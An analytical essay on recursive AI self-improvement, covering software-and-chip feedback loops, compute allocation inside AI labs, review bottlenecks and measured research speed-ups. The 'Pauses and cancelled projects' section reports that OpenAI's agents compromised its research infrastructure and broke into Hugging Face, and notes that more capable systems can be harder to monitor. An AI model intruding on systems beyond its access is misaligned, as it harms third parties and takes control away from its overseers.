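When the two own effects are 0.6, progress accelerates only if software and chips also help each other enough. The product of the cross effects must be greater than (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. In the example it is 0.25, but if better software helped chip research by only 0.3, the product would be 0.15 and both loops would fade. The speed-ups that design-software companies report can't be used to estimate software's effect on chip research, because they measure how fast engineers finish a task, not how fast chips improve.

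In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing power. They calibrate the model with labour's share of income, past returns to research and the share of tasks that AI can do. They report that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth, and that 8% would double the economy's growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished so slowly.

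In another calculation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The calculation assumes Cobb-Douglas production, in which the tasks people still do cannot cap output, so the result is far from a forecast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but automating a small, fixed share of tasks is not enough.

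Ord objects that equations of this kind ignore generation time. This omission is most serious for hardware. In six years, a company might bring out several generations of chips, but there would be time for only one or two rounds of building factories. Even in the model, reaching infinity can take many decades when the loops are only just strong enough.

### Can steady growth in computing power cause an explosion?

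Most analyses of a software intelligence explosion assume a fixed stock of chips, but the world's computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. The two-loop example might seem to support the simpler argument that accounting for this growth makes an explosion more likely.

If AI research doesn't speed up chip design or production, computing power keeps growing at the same rate. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of computing power and software efficiency, so computing power then adds only a constant. The growth rate of effective compute can keep rising only if the growth rate of software efficiency does.

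More chips also speed up software research, but this does not change the conclusion when the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. The effects on software research are the same as before, except that the second column now represents all computing power, including the number of chips. Software's growth rate settles at 1.25 times that of computing power, where it equals 0.6 times itself plus 0.5 times the growth rate of computing power.

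| Computing power | Software progress in the long run |
|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Fades |
| Doubles every seven months, whatever AI does | Settles at one doubling every 5.6 months |
| Grows through AI research, as in the two-loop example | Keeps accelerating |

The argument for an explosion therefore works only if AI makes computing power grow faster and faster. AI could do this by improving chip technology, by helping to build factories or by earning money that pays for more of both. Growth at the present rate is not enough, nor is it evidence of a strong hardware loop, since heavy investment could produce the same growth. Chan and colleagues observe that better chips have powered better chip-design tools for decades. Yet hardware companies have needed ever more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

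Steady growth in computing power could still make a large practical difference. If software's own effect were 0.9 instead of 0.6, software growth would settle at five times the growth rate of computing power. Software would then double about every six weeks for as long as the supply of chips could sustain the growth in computing power. This would not be a self-sustaining acceleration, but the difference might matter little to people living through it. The one exception to the rule is an own effect of exactly 1, at which steady growth in computing power would make software growth accelerate indefinitely, though software would not reach infinity in a finite time.

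Even a strong hardware loop might start too late to prevent a slowdown. Suppose automated research begins with software efficiency doubling every month, the own effect is 0.6, β is 1, and no new computing power arrives for a year. By the end of that year, software is about 39 times more efficient, but its doubling time has lengthened to more than four months. New chips could then speed up software progress again.

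Davidson and colleagues describe a similar course as the bumpy scenario, in which a rapid software explosion slows after a roughly thousandfold gain and the hardware loops drive progress later, slowly at first. They also find a faster scenario plausible. If software improved at least a millionfold before slowing, AI systems might shorten chip-making delays so much that no slowdown would be noticeable. They would have to speed up work at factories and building sites, most of which is done by companies other than the AI laboratory.

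## Would the research effort go to the bottleneck in practice?

A laboratory whose researchers could relieve a shortage still has to notice it and assign researchers to it. The theory of directed technical change assumes that both steps happen, since its inventors know what each input is worth and work where the reward is greatest. In a real company, managers have to guess what an input is worth, and the company doesn't own many of the inputs.

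### Finding the scarce input

To find its bottleneck, a laboratory would need to know how much progress one more chip or one more researcher would add. No accounting system records this. Managers see prices, headcounts and queues. A long queue for chips can mislead them into thinking that compute is the bottleneck, because teams that get chips for free will ask for more as long as another experiment has any value. The queue would form even if another researcher would add more progress than another chip.

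Spending is more informative. A company that minimises its costs spends on chips and salaries until the last dollar on each brings the same progress. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this to estimate research effort, but note that if a company doesn't choose its inputs well, the shares reflect only what it believes the inputs are worth.

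Suppose a laboratory spends 70% of its budget on compute and 30% on staff. If this split maximizes research effort, 1% more compute would raise effort by 0.7%, an elasticity of 0.7. If the elasticities of compute and staff are actually 0.5 each, an extra dollar spent on staff would raise effort 2.3 times as much as an extra dollar spent on compute. The laboratory's accounts would show the same 70/30 split in both cases.

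The beliefs may also be out of date, because a company that orders chips in advance has to guess what its researchers will be short of when the chips arrive. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of research spending, which would help show whether companies are replacing staff with machines. But chips count as capital whether they run AI researchers or experiments, so outsiders would also need to know how a company divides its chips between the two.

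### Where the computing power goes

The best public evidence on allocation is Epoch AI's estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Epoch worked from press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors. It put the total at $5 billion and estimated that the final runs cost about $500 million. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released.

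These accounting details probably explain a conflict in the evidence on compute bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute, which matches the investor figures of $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. Epoch AI doubled the research figure because OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years. It then combined research and training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. If the final training runs cost only $500 million, most of the $3 billion labeled "training" must have gone to something else.

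One model, GPT-4.5, accounts for most of the final-run cost. It cost around $400 million at the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chip count, run length and hourly price. The 10% share could therefore change a lot from year to year.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They caution that these figures measure money, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments used 20% of the chips' capacity and final runs used 35%, for example, OpenAI's final runs would have done about 16% of the calculations. Automated researchers could also reduce that waste. If experiments used 35% of the chips'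 capacity instead of 20%, a laboratory could run 75% more of them on the same chips.

This shows that OpenAI thought work outside the final runs was worth nine times as much spending as the runs themselves, in a year when AI agents did little of the research. It doesn't show that experiments were the bottleneck.

### Running researchers or running experiments

A chip running an AI researcher can't also run an experiment. At the best split of chips between these uses, moving one chip in either direction would leave progress unchanged. How the best split changes as each chip runs more researchers depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. If the two have equal weights and each experiment needs as much compute as before, the best ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips is n^(σ−1), where n is the number of researchers per chip relative to the start.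 The next table applies this formula to a fixed stock of chips.

| Researchers per chip, relative to the start | Best share of chips for researchers, σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% | 76% |
| 100 | 20% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 50% | 97% |

When σ is 0.7, a laboratory whose AI researchers come to need less compute should use fewer chips to run them. It still gets many more researchers than before, and it can use the chips it saves for their experiments.

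The laboratory doesn't have to find the exact split, but shifting too many chips to researchers could be much worse than changing nothing. With σ at 0.7 and 100 times more researchers per chip, staying at 50% would leave it with 22% less research effort than the best split. Giving researchers 90% of the chips would leave it with 81% less.

*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for that family of models, reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would barely affect experiments, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would leave only half of the research compute for everything else.

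A rough calculation suggests that the current share is well below 50%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. If 3,000 researchers averaged $3,000 a day, they would use $3.3 billion a year, or about 7% of a $50 billion compute budget. The headcount and the average are guesses. Customer prices probably overstate the cost to OpenAI, but part of the budget pays for serving customers, so the share of research compute alone could be higher.

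Coding agents have mainly taken over work that people used to do, so the hundredfold growth doesn't show that thinking can replace experiments. Experiments increased too. OpenAI says that the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though its computing power had also grown. With a fixed stock of chips, agents and experiments could not both keep using more computing power.

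Cunningham and colleagues suggest another test of the feedback loop: multiply the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on running AI researchers by the value of a more capable model, measured in extra inference compute. Estimates from 2023 imply that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more inference compute. A laboratory would therefore have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. At a share of 7%, each point would raise research effort by only 1% to 2%.

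Cunningham and colleagues warn that the 2023 estimates are out of date. The method also leaves out any saving on experiments, and it would understate the loop's strength if laboratories had been slow to recognise how useful AI researchers were. But it poses a problem for the optimistic view if researchers and experiments are complements. A well-run laboratory would then spend a falling share of its budget on AI researchers as they got cheaper, so this route to the threshold would become harder.

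### Who decides what to work on

AI companies can move chips between projects quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up for about 85% of the decline. These figures cover only reinforcement learning, and they imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of that computing power and that the total fell by about 2%.

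Researchers clearly had other uses for the chips, but OpenAI didn't measure how valuable those uses were, and a laboratory could keep all its chips busy while neglecting its bottleneck.

Deciding who gets compute may be harder to automate than the research itself. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter article, describes how a researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide compute. The article argues that if compute stays scarce, dividing it up will remain a matter of bureaucracy and internal politics. If a project took ten weeks of research and two weeks of waiting for approval, making the research ten times faster would cut the total from 12 weeks to three, making the project only four times faster.

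At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and choose which ideas to pursue. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. That small share is weak evidence by itself, because choosing a direction takes far fewer words than writing the code.

The most encouraging evidence about AI judgement is the comparison at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers 64% of the time. But the company had selected 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models can catch some mistakes, but these results don't show that they would allocate research effort better than people do.

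AI labour may also go where it is easiest to use instead of where it is most needed. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, which suggests it was not a high priority.

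### Duplicated work and human review

A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers has to keep them from duplicating each other's work. If 1,000 agents each picked one of 1,000 equally promising ideas at random, they would cover only about 632 of them, and 37% of the work would be duplication. Copies of the same model would probably make even more similar choices. A shared list of who is doing what would easily solve this particular problem.

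Anthropic ran a small test of such cooperation, in which agents shared findings while working in parallel on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Research directions with no agreed score would be harder to coordinate.

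People also have to check much of the output. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review had become a new bottleneck. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, computing's version of the weak-links argument.

Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change. After testing Claude on past changes, the company estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused earlier claude.ai failures. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs. Anthropic also says that its staff now produce far more ideas, projects and tools than the company can pursue.

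OpenAI depends on human attention too. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI has one good example of AI relieving a bottleneck and freeing people to work on another. Several teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents became good at this troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions to concentrate on other improvements. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks. It also says compute already limits progress and may matter more as other shortages ease.

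### Customers, suppliers and rivals

Customers compete with researchers for chips. In a post about the efficiency of GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol, working without human help, made several of the improvements that get more output from the same hardware. This is a clear case of a company using AI to relieve a shortage, but the immediate shortage was of computing power for customers. The chips this frees up will help OpenAI's researchers only if growing customer demand doesn't use them up.

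Serving customers can still help research indirectly, because revenue pays for more chips. A company that gave all its capacity to research might make faster progress for a few months but then have less money for computing power the next year. So the most profitable bottleneck to relieve is not always the one that limits AI research.

AI companies can rent existing chips from other companies. In 2024, OpenAI rented nearly all the computing hardware it used from cloud companies. Anthropic and Google now rent some capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. But a laboratory cannot send its AI researchers to reorganise a supplier's factory unless the supplier agrees, and suppliers have their own priorities. The supplier would have to share its data and let outsiders change equipment it depends on. It would also need to believe that demand would last, since new chip-making capacity takes years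 to build and longer to pay for itself.

Rivals also weaken the incentive. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from a competitor can avoid much of the cost. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their data and call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax spends a larger share on final training, which fits the idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. To the extent that discoveries leak, a laboratory gains less from solving a problem the whole industry shares than from improving something only it can use.

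### Pauses and cancelled projects

Companies may also choose not to do research that would speed up progress. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the same incident in which they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI temporarily shut down the system it used to run training tasks, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, and some remained paused.

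Part of the response was research. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI moved its effort to the bottleneck, much as optimists predict. It hopes that automated researchers will do more of this work in future, but warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, so safety might take longer to establish just as other research gets faster.

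Short pauses would take up a larger share of the time if research were faster. Suppose every 52 weeks of research at the 2026 pace comes with a two-week pause. If research became ten times faster, the same work would take 5.2 weeks plus the two-week pause. The total would fall from 54 weeks to 7.2, so overall progress would be about 7.5 times faster instead of ten.

Longer pauses would depend on competitors. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argues that stopping alone would mostly change which company leads. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A mandatory limit would reduce the role of competition, but researchers could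 not remove that limit simply by finding a better algorithm.

Local opposition can also limit the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years, compared with OpenAI's commitment of $50 billion for 2026 alone. The loss of capacity may be smaller than the total cancelled, because companies can build elsewhere. AI could help design data centres that need less electricity or water, but residents and officials would still have to accept them.

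### Has AI research sped up?

If AI labour were reaching the main bottlenecks, laboratories should be making faster progress. Anthropic's index of research automation measures the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rather than the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

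That is a very fast change, but the resulting speed-up could still be modest. If the 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if the automated tasks were not the ones delaying projects.

AI systems have become better at research tasks. On a set of internal tests that OpenAI uses to measure progress towards self-improvement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. On a version of the NanoGPT task, the score rose from 2.65% to 9.69%, though the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher, at 14.5%. These tests measure how well a model does the tasks it receives, not whether those tasks are the ones holding back research.

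The resulting models' capabilities are a more relevant measure. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, down from every seven months. But its examples do not show a further acceleration since coding agents arrived. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that. That is about 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second, when agents were doing much more of the work.

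Three models are too few to show that progress slowed. If Sonnet 3.7's true figure were one hour, the first year would have had 3.9 doublings and the second 3.6. Still, these numbers show no speedup as people delegated more research to AI.

It would also be hard to attribute a clear acceleration to automated researchers while companies are buying so many more chips. To separate the two effects, outsiders would need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories and how each laboratory divides its spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list both among the figures they most want companies to publish.
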